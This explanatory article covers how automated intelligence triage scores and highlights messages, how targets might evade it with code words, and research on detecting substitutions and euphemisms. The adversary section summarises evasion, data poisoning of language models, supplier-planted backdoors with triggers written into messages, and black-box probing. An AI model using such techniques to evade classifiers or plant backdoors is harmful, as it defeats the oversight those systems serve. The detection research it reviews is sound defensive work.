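# How targets of surveillance can manipulate text classifiers and the evidence they highlight

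## How automated triage selects a message and shows its evidence

Intelligence agencies use software to separate the messages and documents an analyst will read from those nobody will, a process usually called triage. The software can be as simple as a list of suspicious words or as elaborate as a large language model. Many such tools also highlight the words or passages that supposedly justify the choice, so the analyst can quickly see why a message was selected. A target of collection, meaning a person or group whose communications an agency gathers, may want to keep a message from reaching an analyst at all, or to make the software highlight innocuous words while relying on different ones. How far either is possible depends on how the software sorts messages and how much of it an outsider can see or influence.

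### Why agencies sort text by machine

The agencies cite volume as their reason for automating triage. David Imbordino, who heads the cybersecurity directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how to use AI so that "we could triage so much more". He expected analysts to evaluate scattered information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He was describing a plan, so it is unclear from his remarks what the NSA already runs. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that the NSA had used AI for decades, and he attributed the change to what the newest models can do.

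Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made much the same case in May 2026, when she said that AI can help spies "find needles in haystacks quicker than ever before", according to SecurityWeek. In a 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned, the London defence think tank RUSI had already listed the filtering and triage of material from bulk collection among the ways agencies could use AI.

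Whether messages are collected in bulk matters a good deal for triage. US agencies gather foreign communications under two main authorities, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Collection under Section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act starts from a selector, such as a phone number or email address, tied to a specific foreign target. It had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. (Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continues under earlier court approvals.) Executive Order 12333 permits collection overseas without a named target. Under one such programme, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days.

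When an agency collects a message using a selector, it already knows whose message it has, and triage mostly determines whether and how soon someone reads it. In bulk collection, nobody has picked out the sender beforehand, so the wording and data on who contacted whom may be all that distinguishes one message from millions of others. Changing the wording could therefore help the sender most in bulk collection.

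The clearest public account of message triage in use is a second-hand one from Israel. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* describes a system called "noisy message", which the military intelligence unit Unit 8200 developed. The system scans every text message that Palestinians in the West Bank send one another and uses AI to pick out those containing particular keywords, which suggests that it relies mainly on a word list.

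The campaign group Privacy International spent a year researching British intelligence agencies' use of AI and published its findings in November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that the AI in use can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track movement and identify intelligence targets. The conclusion is tentative because the researchers could not send freedom-of-information requests to the British agencies and worked instead from leaked documents, procurement requests and public speeches. Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* acknowledges that they also extrapolated from what police forces and foreign agencies do.

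So agencies triage text by machine and want to do more of it. Little is publicly known about which models they use, where they set their cut-offs or what analysts see on screen. The steps below describe how such systems work in general.

### From arrival to highlight

The triage system receives a message as text. If the message began as speech or in a foreign language, other software may already have transcribed or translated it, and any error in the transcript or translation carries through to every later step.

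Next, the system scores the message. The oldest method is a watchlist, a list of words that cause the system to select any message containing them, so the score is only yes or no. A classifier is a model that learns from human-labelled examples to give a text a score or a label such as "relevant". A language model can do the same job from a written instruction, such as "Does this message concern a planned act of violence?" Language models change how people can avoid selection, because they match meaning rather than spelling. Just Security gives the example that a model asked to find who is organising a protest can pick out a person whose own messages never contain the word "protest".

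The system then selects every message that scores above a threshold. The choice of threshold depends on staffing as much as on accuracy. Suppose an agency collects a million messages a day, of which 100 are relevant. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning that it selects 90 of the 100, and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly selects 1% of the irrelevant messages. That comes to about 10,000 irrelevant messages a day, so analysts open about 112 messages for each relevant one they find. If the agency raises the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1%, the number of wrongly selected messages falls to about 1,000 a day, but recall also falls, perhaps to 60%, which leaves 40 relevant messages a day unread.

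An agency with few readers and a lot of text has good reason to set the threshold high. This helps the target of collection, whose message only has to score below the threshold and doesn't need to look innocent.

The system may show one of four kinds of highlight for each message it selects. A matched watchlist word is the listed word that triggered the selection, marked where it appears in the message. An attribution is a number for each word that is supposed to measure how much the word contributed to the decision, usually displayed as darker or lighter shading. An extracted rationale is a passage that the model picks out first and then uses as the only basis for its decision. A quotation is a passage that a language model copies from the message and gives as the reason for its answer.

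Analysts have professional reasons to want such evidence. A US intelligence directive, ICD 206, requires finished reports to include sourcing that readers can check. Just Security has published doubts that language models can meet this standard, because nobody can reliably trace a model's statement to its source and the same question may get a different answer when repeated. Government researchers have been working on the problem. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), from the NSA's technical journal The Next Wave, describes a prototype that retrieves and summarises documents, which four research institutions designed for the "trustworthiness and transparency" that intelligence analysts require. Because it is a research prototype, it does not show what analysts see in their daily work.

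### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes the arithmetic visible. Take the message "the attack will be tomorrow" and a classifier that gives every word a weight: +2.0 for "attack", +0.5 for "tomorrow" and 0 for all other words. The classifier adds the weights of the words in the message to a constant of −1.0, which every message receives:

score = 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = +1.5

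The system selects a message if its score is above a threshold of 0. The constant puts a message with no words that suggest relevance below this threshold, which is appropriate because most messages are irrelevant. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability, so the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.5. This message has a probability of 0.82, so the system selects it and highlights "attack", the word with the largest weight.

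A working classifier of this type may have tens of thousands of weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples, but it computes the same kind of sum. Spam filters have long used such classifiers. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), spam filters were also among the first systems that researchers showed how to evade, and by 2004 there were known ways to craft messages that these additive, or linear, classifiers get wrong.

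In the toy classifier, the attributions are exact. "Attack" contributed 2.0 because its weight is 2.0. In larger models, words interact, so "attack" should count differently next to "convoy" than next to "heart", and the model stores no single number for the word's contribution. Post-hoc explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which compute attributions for a model after its training, estimate one by altering the message and recording how the score changes.

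### Faithful highlights and convincing ones

A highlight is faithful if it shows what drove the model's decision, whether or not it looks sensible to the analyst.

The check is easy for the toy classifier. Removing "attack" lowers the message's score to −0.5 and the system drops it, but removing "tomorrow" leaves a score of +1.0 and the system still selects it. The decision depended on "attack", so the highlight is faithful.

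Suppose another classifier has the same constant and threshold, but "tomorrow" weighs +2.5 and "attack" weighs nothing. The message again scores +1.5. Suppose also that the display still highlights "attack", whether through a fault or by design. The analyst sees the same message, probability and highlighted word as before, but the highlight is now false. This classifier would select "lunch tomorrow" at +1.5 and pass over "the attack will be tonight" at −1.0, which she could not discover from the highlighted message alone.

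A classifier may learn from its training examples that relevant messages tend to carry a certain email service's footer. A faithful highlight, one that shows what the classifier relied on, will then fall on the footer. The display is working and has exposed a fault in the model, although it looks to the analyst like a malfunction in the display.

The four kinds of highlight differ in how far their faithfulness is guaranteed. A matched watchlist word is always faithful, because the rule only checks whether the word is present. With an extracted rationale, the final decision rests on that passage alone, but this doesn't explain why the model chose it. An attribution from a post-hoc explainer is an estimate. A language model's quotation has the weakest guarantee. The analyst or a simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words occur in the message, but words can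 occur there without driving the decision, as with the second toy classifier's "attack".

### What an adversary can control, and what an adversary can know

Attacks on a triage system fall into groups by what the attacker controls. NIST lists six capabilities, which for triage reduce to control over the wording of messages, part of the training data, or the model itself.

Targets of surveillance control the wording of the messages they send. NIST defines an evasion attack as changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. This is harder with text than with images. An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, but words can't be changed in such small steps, and the altered message must still mean the same thing. That last constraint is looser for people under surveillance, because only the intended receiver has to understand the message, and sender and receiver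 can make arrangements beforehand.

An attacker who controls training data can poison it by inserting or modifying examples so that the model learns something wrong. Targets of collection seldom have that control. If an agency trains its classifier on intercepted messages, targets write some of the examples, but the agency's analysts label them. Targets have more opportunity to poison language models, because developers train these on enormous quantities of public text. An article in The Next Wave warns that malicious actors might poison such a model "from afar" by publishing many inconspicuous pages with false content on a chosen topic. The warning is about models giving wrong answers. Changing how a model judges one group's messages would be a narrower and probably harder task.

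Control over the model means being able to change its parameters or the code around it, which a target of collection can do only through a supplier or an insider. Agencies depend on suppliers. Kosiba said the NSA wants access to all commercial models, and Privacy International thinks British agencies probably work with outside companies for some of their AI software. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. NIST points out that a backdoor attack needs control over both the training and the later input. In surveillance, someone at the supplier could plant the backdoor and the target of collection could write the trigger into a message.

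Apart from what attackers control, what they know about the classifier affects how easily they can evade it. In the toy classifier, someone who has the weights can see that "attack" adds 2.0 to the score and that any change that lowers the score by 1.5 will keep the message from being selected. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge a white-box attack. Someone who lacks the weights but can submit messages and see the verdicts can learn nearly as much by trial. Removing "tomorrow" leaves the verdict unchanged, while removing "attack" flips it. This is a black-box attack with query access. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to evade a classifier, according to NIST, and some work even when the attacker sees only the final label. Someone with neither the weights nor query access has to guess, knowing only that "attack" sounds like a word an agency would look for.

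NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they go through interfaces that are open for normal use. Online services have such interfaces, but an intelligence agency sends no verdict back to the people it monitors. A group might infer something from an arrest or a raid, but such evidence comes late and has many possible causes other than one message. A target of collection is therefore worse placed than the attackers in most of the research, and success rates from experiments that let attackers query the classifier freely will overstate what a target could do.

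An attacker without access to an agency's model can practise on a substitute, because a message that fools one model often has some chance of fooling another. A close substitute is easy to find if the agency uses a commercial or freely downloadable model. An attacker could also steal the model itself. The Next Wave article opens its case with an invented scenario in which foreign hackers obtain a copy of an AI-driven intrusion detector and study it to craft traffic that will evade it.

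Attackers who guess blindly can also do better than the research literature might suggest. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that judged pages by their appearance and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had deliberately manipulated. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using elaborate optimisation methods.

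Those 100 cases all came from pages that the detector had sent to analysts, so they could not include any manipulation good enough to make a page look plainly legitimate. Highlights on text have the same limitation. A system shows them only on messages it has selected, so an analyst could study every highlight from the past year, all of them faithful, and learn nothing about the messages that scored just under the threshold.

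If a model fails to flag someone who later carries out an attack, Just Security observes, nobody can know whether the model missed something or the behaviour was unforeseeable. An agency that stores messages can still find one that triage missed, but only if it later has a reason to look up the sender. According to The New Arab, the mass storage of Palestinians' phone calls lets Israeli officers go back to the past conversations of someone who has since become a target.

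## Code words and euphemisms in intercepted messages

The simplest way to get a message past a watchlist is to leave out the listed word and write another in its place. The toy classifier gave "the attack will be tomorrow" a score of +1.5. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed that "complex" will mean "attack", so the message becomes "the complex will be tomorrow". "Complex" has a weight of 0:

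score = 0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5

The message now scores below the threshold of 0, so no analyst sees it. A watchlist containing "attack" fails in the same way.

If the agency learns the replacement word, it can list that too, but listing a common word gives analysts many irrelevant messages to read. Suppose a group uses "wedding" to mean an attack, and one message in 500 mentions a wedding. If an agency collects a million messages a day, listing "wedding" would give its analysts about 2,000 more to read each day, nearly all of them about actual weddings.

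### Four kinds of disguise

Some disguises need a secret agreement and others don't. Imagine a student residence that bans alcohol and scans residents' messages for the word "beer".

The students might agree over lunch to use "textbooks" as a code word for beer. A receiver who missed the lunch will take "I'm bringing twelve textbooks on Friday" for an odd remark about studying, and nothing in the message will match the watchlist. The code word can still be noticed because it doesn't fit its context, since people rarely take twelve textbooks to a party or ask whether textbooks are cold. Anyone who was at the lunch can also reveal the code.

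A group might instead gradually start writing "refreshments" as a euphemism without anyone proposing it. A newcomer picks it up after a few messages, without a briefing. An outsider who reads enough of the messages can also work it out, because the whole group keeps using the word in the same kinds of sentence.

An altered spelling such as "b33r" is the easiest disguise for the receiver, who only needs to be able to read English. It gets past a list that contains only the correct spelling, but it is conspicuous because hardly anyone types "b33r" by accident. A program can also turn the digits back into letters before it checks the list.

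A student can also avoid naming the thing at all. "The stuff that comes in kegs" is a description, which a language model or anyone with general knowledge can work out. "What we had too much of at Tom's birthday" is an allusion, which the receiver can understand only if they were at the birthday or heard about it. Both phrases use ordinary words. Their vagueness gives them away, but a display that highlights single words has nothing suitable to mark.

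### Abid Naseer's wedding

Abid Naseer, a 22-year-old Pakistani student in Manchester, used what prosecutors said was an agreed code in a plot to bomb a shopping centre. On 3 April 2009 he wrote to a man in Peshawar whom he called Sohaib. He announced a nikah, an Islamic wedding, to a bride named Nadia "after the 15th and before the 20th of this month", and told Sohaib to be ready between those dates. According to Just Security's *A Terrorist Conspiracy Via Email*, American prosecutors later argued that the wedding meant a car bombing, Nadia meant ammonium nitrate, and Sohaib was Naseer's al-Qaeda handler.

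Naseer had been writing to Sohaib about various women for months. Prosecutors took each name to stand for an explosive or an ingredient with the same initial, such as Huma for hydrogen peroxide and Fozia for flour. The initials don't match for Gulnaz, a woman "fond of money", whom the prosecutor took to be a bomb made with spices because spices can be expensive. That reading seems much weaker. Someone who already believes there is a code can make most remarks about women fit it.

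Better support came from Najibullah Zazi, who also wrote to the same email account. He had trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan in 2008 and planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's sentencing memorandum, *United States v. Najibullah Zazi* (2019), his contact, whom he knew as Ahmad, told him before he went home to report that the "marriage" or "wedding" was ready once he had built the explosives. Shortly before driving from Colorado to New York, Zazi emailed Ahmad that "the marriage is ready".

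Zazi pleaded guilty in 2010 and was the first government witness at Naseer's trial in Brooklyn in 2015, where he explained the code. Because he had never met Naseer, he could tell the jury what the handler had taught him but not what Naseer had meant.

Naseer, who represented himself, denied that there was any code. He said that Nadia and Huma were real women, that he was "a bit desperate" to find a wife and that he had met Sohaib in a chat room. But officers of MI5, the British security service, had watched him for weeks without seeing him with a woman. A former girlfriend testified that he had called off their wedding in late March, days before he told Sohaib that he was getting married.

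The jury convicted him on all three counts after just over a day. The judge sentenced him to 40 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Al-Qaeda Operative Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*.

British authorities had been more cautious about what the emails could prove. In 2009 MI5 thought the wedding "most likely" meant an attack and that the girls' names could mean ingredients. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, the tribunal that hears national security deportation cases, would not call this clearly wrong, but its *Open Judgment* (2009) described the lack of any explosives as "at least a significant gap". British prosecutors never charged Naseer. The searches did find large quantities of flour and oil, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Al-qaeda Operative Extradited To United States*, but both are common kitchen ingredients.

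### How the emails came to notice

Police arrested Naseer and eleven others on 8 April 2009, five days after the wedding email. On 17 April the FBI asked Yahoo for the contents of three email accounts, including Naseer's and the handler's. It told Yahoo that searches after the arrests had uncovered the addresses, which were "previously unknown to investigators". The request is an exhibit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Abid Naseer* (2014). In that filing, prosecutors told the court that they had obtained the emails through the request and a search warrant, not through foreign intelligence surveillance.

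Investigators found the wedding message saved as a document on a pen drive. It looked like a personal email about the weather and a wedding, but police told suspects on 18 April that they believed it was code, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Sher and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2015). So investigators probably first read it when Naseer was already in custody.

An agency may have seen the message earlier. The FBI also told Yahoo that British police had been reviewing the suspects' communications beforehand, and had made the arrests because of what some of them contained. Evidence from undisclosed sources pointed to an attack in the week of 13 April, which overlaps with the dates of the wedding. The Independent reported in 2010 that detectives had intercepted Naseer's emails. According to Common Dreams' *NSA surveillance played little role foiling terror plots experts say*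 (2013), police brought the arrests forward after a photographer took a picture of a senior officer carrying secret papers about the operation into Downing Street, so the timing of the arrests doesn't settle the question.

According to a statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the NSA intercepted Zazi's coded emails to Pakistan on 6 and 7 September 2009 under Section 702, under which surveillance starts from a foreign target's address or number. The NSA alerted the FBI, which then obtained Zazi's identity from a company. The US government's privacy oversight board concluded that the tip-off "came about by monitoring an overseas foreigner", The Washington Times (2018) reported.

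When the NSA's internet surveillance became public in 2013, officials cited the case as proof of its value. BuzzFeed News' *Public documents contradict claim email spying foiled terror* disputed this, arguing that agents had simply watched an address that British police had linked to terrorists months before. David Davis, a former British minister, also credited traditional investigative work in Britain with finding the address. The two sides disagreed about whether the NSA's programme was necessary, but both said the lead was the handler's address. Nothing in the public documents suggests that software picked out either man's emails because of their wording.

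Selecting messages by address works regardless of what they contain. The NSA would have collected "the bomb is ready" just as it collected "the marriage is ready", because it was monitoring the recipient's account. A code could then mislead only the person reading the message, and a reader who knows that the recipient works for al-Qaeda will not take a mention of marriage literally. Zazi had created a new email address to contact Ahmad, but Ahmad was using the one that British police had found in April.

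Investigators learned the handler's address from arrests that followed weeks of physical surveillance. Without it, Naseer's message would have been one of a great many about weddings in a bulk collection, and the code would probably have kept investigators from reading it.

### What a highlighter could have shown

Suppose a triage system had sent Naseer's April email to an analyst. A watchlist of violent words would have marked nothing in it. A classifier with a post-hoc explainer would have shaded the words that raised the score, perhaps "nikah", "families" or the dates. Even if the shading faithfully showed what raised the score, the email would still have read as a wedding announcement.

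If the system had selected the email because of the recipient's address, a faithful highlight would mark the address. A display that can only mark words in the body of a message would have to stay blank or mark words that had played no part in the selection.

A language model given the recipient's identity might have done better by quoting the oddest passage. Naseer wrote that he wished Sohaib could join the party, so Sohaib wasn't coming, yet Sohaib was supposed to be ready. The wedding was about two weeks away but was set for a range of dates instead of a single day. An analyst who saw those lines together might well have become suspicious. But no highlight could have shown her that "nikah" meant a bombing, because that meaning depended on an agreement made outside the text.

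### What it costs to keep a code

Both sides have to agree on a code before they need it, over a channel they already trust. Ahmad gave Zazi the code phrase in person in Peshawar, about nine months before Zazi used it.

A code also covers only what its users thought of in advance. Zazi could report that he was ready, but he had forgotten the proportions for part of the bomb, and the notes he had brought from Pakistan didn't include them. The sentencing memorandum mentions an agreed phrase for readiness but none for quantities. He had to ask, and he sent two increasingly urgent follow-up emails to an account the NSA was monitoring. A larger set of code words would have let him say more, but he would have had to memorise it or keep a written copy that police could find.

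Writing in code also makes the prose awkward. Naseer's prosecutor described his emails as written in "stilted language", according to Reuters. A plotter posing as a suitor lacks the details of a real courtship and has to make remarks that no suitor would make, so a long correspondence in code gets steadily stranger. Sohaib, for example, asked after the girlfriend and then urged Naseer to buy a car. The more women the emails mentioned, the more Naseer had to explain in court.

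The cover story must also match the facts of the sender's life. Software that reads only the message can't check this, but investigators did, and Naseer's broken engagement hurt his case more than any single phrase in the emails.

Finally, everyone who knows a code can reveal it. The handler had given the same phrase to two cells that had no contact with each other, so when Zazi cooperated, he exposed Naseer's emails as well as his own. Separate codes would have limited that damage, but the handler would have had more to remember.

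### Why groups abandon euphemisms that outsiders know

A euphemism protects a group only while outsiders take it literally. Its users can't restrict who learns it, because they teach it to newcomers by using it. Once the warden of the student residence has discovered that a few messages about refreshments were about beer, he can add the word to his list. Few other residents talk about refreshments, so the list will now pick out the drinkers with hardly any false alarms. The word now exposes the students more than plain language would, and they need another. "Wedding" is less exposed to this because so many innocent people use it.

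People change their wording faster when they find out sooner that it has failed. Users of Roblox, a games platform with many child players, find out at once because its chat filter replaces suspect text with hash marks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) collected about 2 million public messages from four games by recording the screen. The filter had masked parts of some 88,000 of them. To see how people responded, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before.

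Many of these users tried again by changing the spelling, swapping letters for digits, shortening the word or rephrasing the sentence. Most often they split the text across several messages. When the filter hid the name of another chat application, one user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking and then described the name in pieces over three messages.

The study also has a category for code words, but all of its examples are substitutes for swearing, mostly abbreviations whose meaning is obvious from the surrounding insults. They have little in common with a code word like "marriage", which people have to agree on beforehand.

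Kaushik and colleagues chose users with at least seven masked messages, so their sample cannot show how common this behaviour is. They also had to infer what the hash marks covered, and many players are children who misspell words anyway. They observed people retrying within a conversation. A group can reasonably be expected to replace a known euphemism for the same reason, but that would happen over weeks or months, which they did not study.

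A small number of users sent most of the masked messages, and the researchers recommend that Roblox examine those users more closely across games. Selecting by sender in this way would catch a persistent offender even when the latest wording is new, much as the handler's address led to Zazi.

People under surveillance see no hash marks showing which words have been recognized, so they may drop a euphemism that no agency had noticed or keep one that analysts have understood for years. Even a clear warning may not make them change their habits. On 16 April 2009, eight days after the Manchester arrests, al-Qaeda's head of external operations wrote to Osama bin Laden about them. Nearly five months later, the handler was still using the same email account, and Zazi was still writing to him about a marriage.

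## How replaced words and euphemisms are detected

A code word that gets past a watchlist can still fit badly in its sentence. For example, "The complex will be tomorrow" contains no suspicious word, but readers can see that something is wrong with it. Software can look for words that fit badly without knowing the code.

### Words that a group uses too often

Skillicorn (2005), in *Beyond Keyword Filtering for Message and Conversation Detection*, argued that replacing listed words creates a detectable pattern. People who write "complex" instead of "attack" use "complex" more often than other people do, and they use it in several messages because they are discussing the attack.

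*Detecting Related Message Traffic*, a set of workshop slides by Skillicorn, describes the method. It starts with a table of how often each noun occurs in each message, with a row for each message and a column for each noun. Singular value decomposition then reduces the hundreds of columns to the few axes along which the messages differ most. When each message is plotted as a point on these axes, most points lie close together, but messages that share an unusual pattern of nouns lie off to one side.

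Skillicorn tried this on about 1,000 simulated messages. He gave ten of them a shared set of six normally uncommon nouns, and those ten stood apart on the plot. They did not stand apart when the shared nouns had normal frequencies, or when the unusual nouns were not shared. He concluded that the method would not single out conversations about ordinary topics or innocent conversations about unusual ones. The second conclusion seems doubtful, because members of a birdwatching club, for example, share unusual nouns for innocent reasons, and the simulation included no such group.

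The method can link messages even when the senders use temporary email addresses or stolen phones. But it looks for patterns across several messages, so it can't detect a plotter who sends only one.

### How badly a word fits its sentence

Three years later, Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn (2008) studied single sentences in *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text*, the source of the "attack" and "complex" sentence. They assumed that a careful group would replace each word with one that is about equally common, so that word frequencies alone wouldn't be enough to detect the substitution. "Complex" is close enough to "attack" in frequency, but "wedding" isn't, because on the list they used "attack" was the 1,072nd most common English word and "wedding" the 2,912th.

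The remaining clue is the context. To find out which words normally occur together, the researchers queried the Yahoo search engine and recorded how many pages matched. In their running example, "campaign" replaced "attack" in the sentence "we expect that the attack will happen tonight".

Sentence oddity is the number of pages containing all the other words of a sentence, in any order, divided by the number that also contain the word in question. A word that belongs in the sentence shouldn't reduce the count much, so its oddity should be low. In one example, about 5.78 million pages contained the other words and 2.42 million also contained "attack", which gives an oddity of 5.78 / 2.42 = 2.4. With "campaign", the oddity is 5.78 / 1.63 = 3.5. An enhanced version excludes pages containing the word from the numerator.

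Another measure counts the pages that contain the exact phrase running from the word to the nearest content word on its left or right. For example, "attack will happen" occurred on 9,260 pages, but "campaign will happen" occurred on only 132.

Hypernym oddity measures how the page count changes when a more general term replaces the word. If the word fits, the count should fall, since "The feline sat by the fire" is rarer than the same sentence with "cat". The count may rise if the word fits badly, because the general term may fit better. Changing "attack" to "operation" lowered the count by 1.11 million pages, while changing "campaign" to "race" raised it by 340,000.

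The last measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a word and a neighbouring phrase occur separately with how often they occur together. This version of the measure is high when the word and the phrase are both common but rarely occur together. It was 67 times as high for "campaign" before "will happen" as for "attack" before the same phrase.

Fong and colleagues used training examples to find the best cut-off for each measure. The table shows some of these cut-offs applied to their example, along with each measure's results on test sentences from emails.

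| Measure | "attack" | "campaign" | Suspicious if | Replacements detected | Ordinary sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence oddity | 2.4 | 3.5 | above 4.6 | 51% | 21% |
| Enhanced sentence oddity | 1.4 | 2.5 | above 0.98 | 72% | 23% |
| Phrase to the left | 50 | 77 | below 155 | 56% | 33% |
| Phrase to the right | 9,260 | 132 | below 612 | 84% | 52% |

The sentence oddity measure flags neither version of the example, and two other measures flag both. Only the measure based on the phrase to the right distinguishes the two versions, but it wrongly flags half of all ordinary sentences.

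The measures work much better together because they make mistakes on different sentences. The researchers combined them in a decision tree, which applies a series of cut-offs. It detected 95% of the replacements in the email sentences and wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary sentences. On more formal text, the rates were 84% and 16%. A random forest, which combines the results of many such trees, did about as well.

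The emails came from the energy company Enron and became public when its staff were prosecuted. The researchers took 1,714 sentences of five to fifteen words, and a program replaced the first noun in each with the next noun on a list ranked by frequency. They did the same with 566 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of news and other formal writing from 1961. For example, "my lunch contained white tuna" became "my package contained white tuna". Another replacement turned "an agent" into "an vote", an error that a spelling checker might have caught. A plotter would not write that, so the detection rate is probably too favourable.

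Fong and colleagues also suggested colouring the suspected words for an analyst. This colouring would differ from an attribution, which marks words that raised a relevance score. In "the complex will be tomorrow", the colouring would mark "complex", the word that matters, but wouldn't show what it stands for.

Later work replaced the search engine with other sources of knowledge. *Investigating the Application of Common-Sense Knowledge-Base for Identifying Term Obfuscation* (Agarwal and Sureka, 2017) used ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, and counted the links between words. In "we will attack the airport with flower", "attack" and "airport" are 2.5 links apart on average, while "flower" is three links from each. Removing "flower" leaves the most closely related words, so the method picks it as the replacement. The distances are a crude measure of relatedness, since "bomb" and "blast"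 are three links apart, the same as "pen" and "blood". The test sentences again came from Enron and Brown, and a program made the replacements.

### Finding euphemisms by filling in blanks

When a program replaces words, researchers know exactly which words were replaced, but people choose euphemisms differently than programs do. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021), Zhu, Gong and colleagues instead looked for euphemisms that real online communities already used. Their method needs a large collection of messages and a list of plain terms for the forbidden subject.

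Take the student residence again, and suppose the warden has everyone's messages but knows only the word "beer". The software collects the messages containing "beer" and blanks the word out:

- "Who left ___ cans in the shower?"
- "Is there any ___ left?"

A masked language model, which is trained to fill in such blanks, then ranks the words that could go in each one. "Beer" should rank near the top for the first message. The second message could just as well be about milk or pizza, so it is little help in finding what residents call beer. The software therefore keeps a message only if at least one of the listed terms is among the model's five top-ranked words.

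For each word in the model's vocabulary, the software adds up the probabilities that the model gives it across the remaining messages. If "refreshments" has a probability of 0.04 in one message and 0.06 in another, its total is 0.10. The words with the highest totals become the candidates. "Refreshments" can get a high total because the researchers first train the model further on the community's messages, and it learns from them that people write "refreshments" where "beer" would fit.

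Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three subjects. For drugs, they used 1.27 million posts from Reddit forums about drugs and dark-web markets. For weapons, they used 310,898 posts from several sources, and for sexual terms, 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab. They checked the candidates against slang dictionaries and a list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Of the ten highest-ranked candidates for each subject, five were correct for drugs, four for weapons and seven for sexual terms. Of the top hundred, 36 were correct for drugs, 20 for weapons and 19 for sexual terms. Without the filtering step, only three of the top ten for drugs were correct.

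Some of the apparent errors were real euphemisms missing from the official list, so these figures are somewhat too low. The researchers could not measure recall, because a listed word might never occur in the posts or might occur only in its literal sense. A second program matched each euphemism to one of 33 drugs. It was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing.

These were good results for 2021, but the method depends on a community using its euphemisms often. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) imitated newly invented terms by keeping only 20 sentences for each of 22 drug euphemisms in a much larger collection. Zhu and colleagues' method found about 10% of the terms at the most generous setting reported. A new method that Li and colleagues designed for such terms found 53%, but a moderator would have to check about 217 flagged words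 for each real euphemism, even though each term occurred 20 times.

### Telling a language model what disguises to expect

A large language model can judge a post without a list of euphemisms or a collection of similar posts. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better when the prompt describes the ways people disguise words. The paper sorts these by how a reader recovers the meaning, into 11 classes divided into 33 finer types.

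The table gives an invented example of each class for the student residence. It also shows what share of the posts containing each kind of disguise OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised as coded, first without the classes in its prompt and then with them.

| Class | Example | Posts | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "b33r" | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sound | "deer" | 331 | 65% | 76% |
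| Shortening | "bevs" | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Cipher or other fixed rule | "reeb" | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Ordinary word with a new meaning | "textbooks" | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| New word built from parts | "beerthday" | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Nickname for someone or something specific | "the Sheriff", for the warden | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Euphemism, description or vagueness | "refreshments" | 135 | 65% | 76% |
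| Metaphor or association | "kegs" | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Emoji or other symbol | a picture of a beer mug | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language or script | "cerveza" | 10 | 40% | 80% |

When the prompt includes the classes, recall is lowest for ordinary words with a new meaning, the class closest to an agreed code word. Among the classes with more than 30 posts, recall improves most for ciphers, perhaps because the description leads the model to try decoding strings it would otherwise ignore. The classes come from the taxonomy under test, so the table may favour that taxonomy somewhat.

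The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from the social network Bluesky, some because they contained likely coded terms and others at random. Two annotators read every post, decided whether it was coded and marked the coded expressions. They assigned the classes only afterwards, so a post could count as coded without fitting one. The annotators agreed closely, and 44.8% of the posts were labelled as coded.

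Three language models then judged the posts using six prompts. One prompt had no taxonomy, four contained taxonomies from earlier research and one contained the new taxonomy. All six included the same four worked examples.

The main score was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low. For whole posts, Firoozfar and colleagues averaged the F1 for coded posts with the F1 for uncoded ones. For the expressions within posts, which they call spans, they used the F1 formula directly.

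| Model | Post F1 | Span F1 | Span precision | Span recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 → 0.839 | 0.599 → 0.662 | 0.791 → 0.707 | 0.483 → 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 → 0.830 | 0.676 → 0.688 | 0.746 → 0.720 | 0.618 → 0.660 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 → 0.822 | 0.599 → 0.645 | 0.683 → 0.713 | 0.534 → 0.589 |

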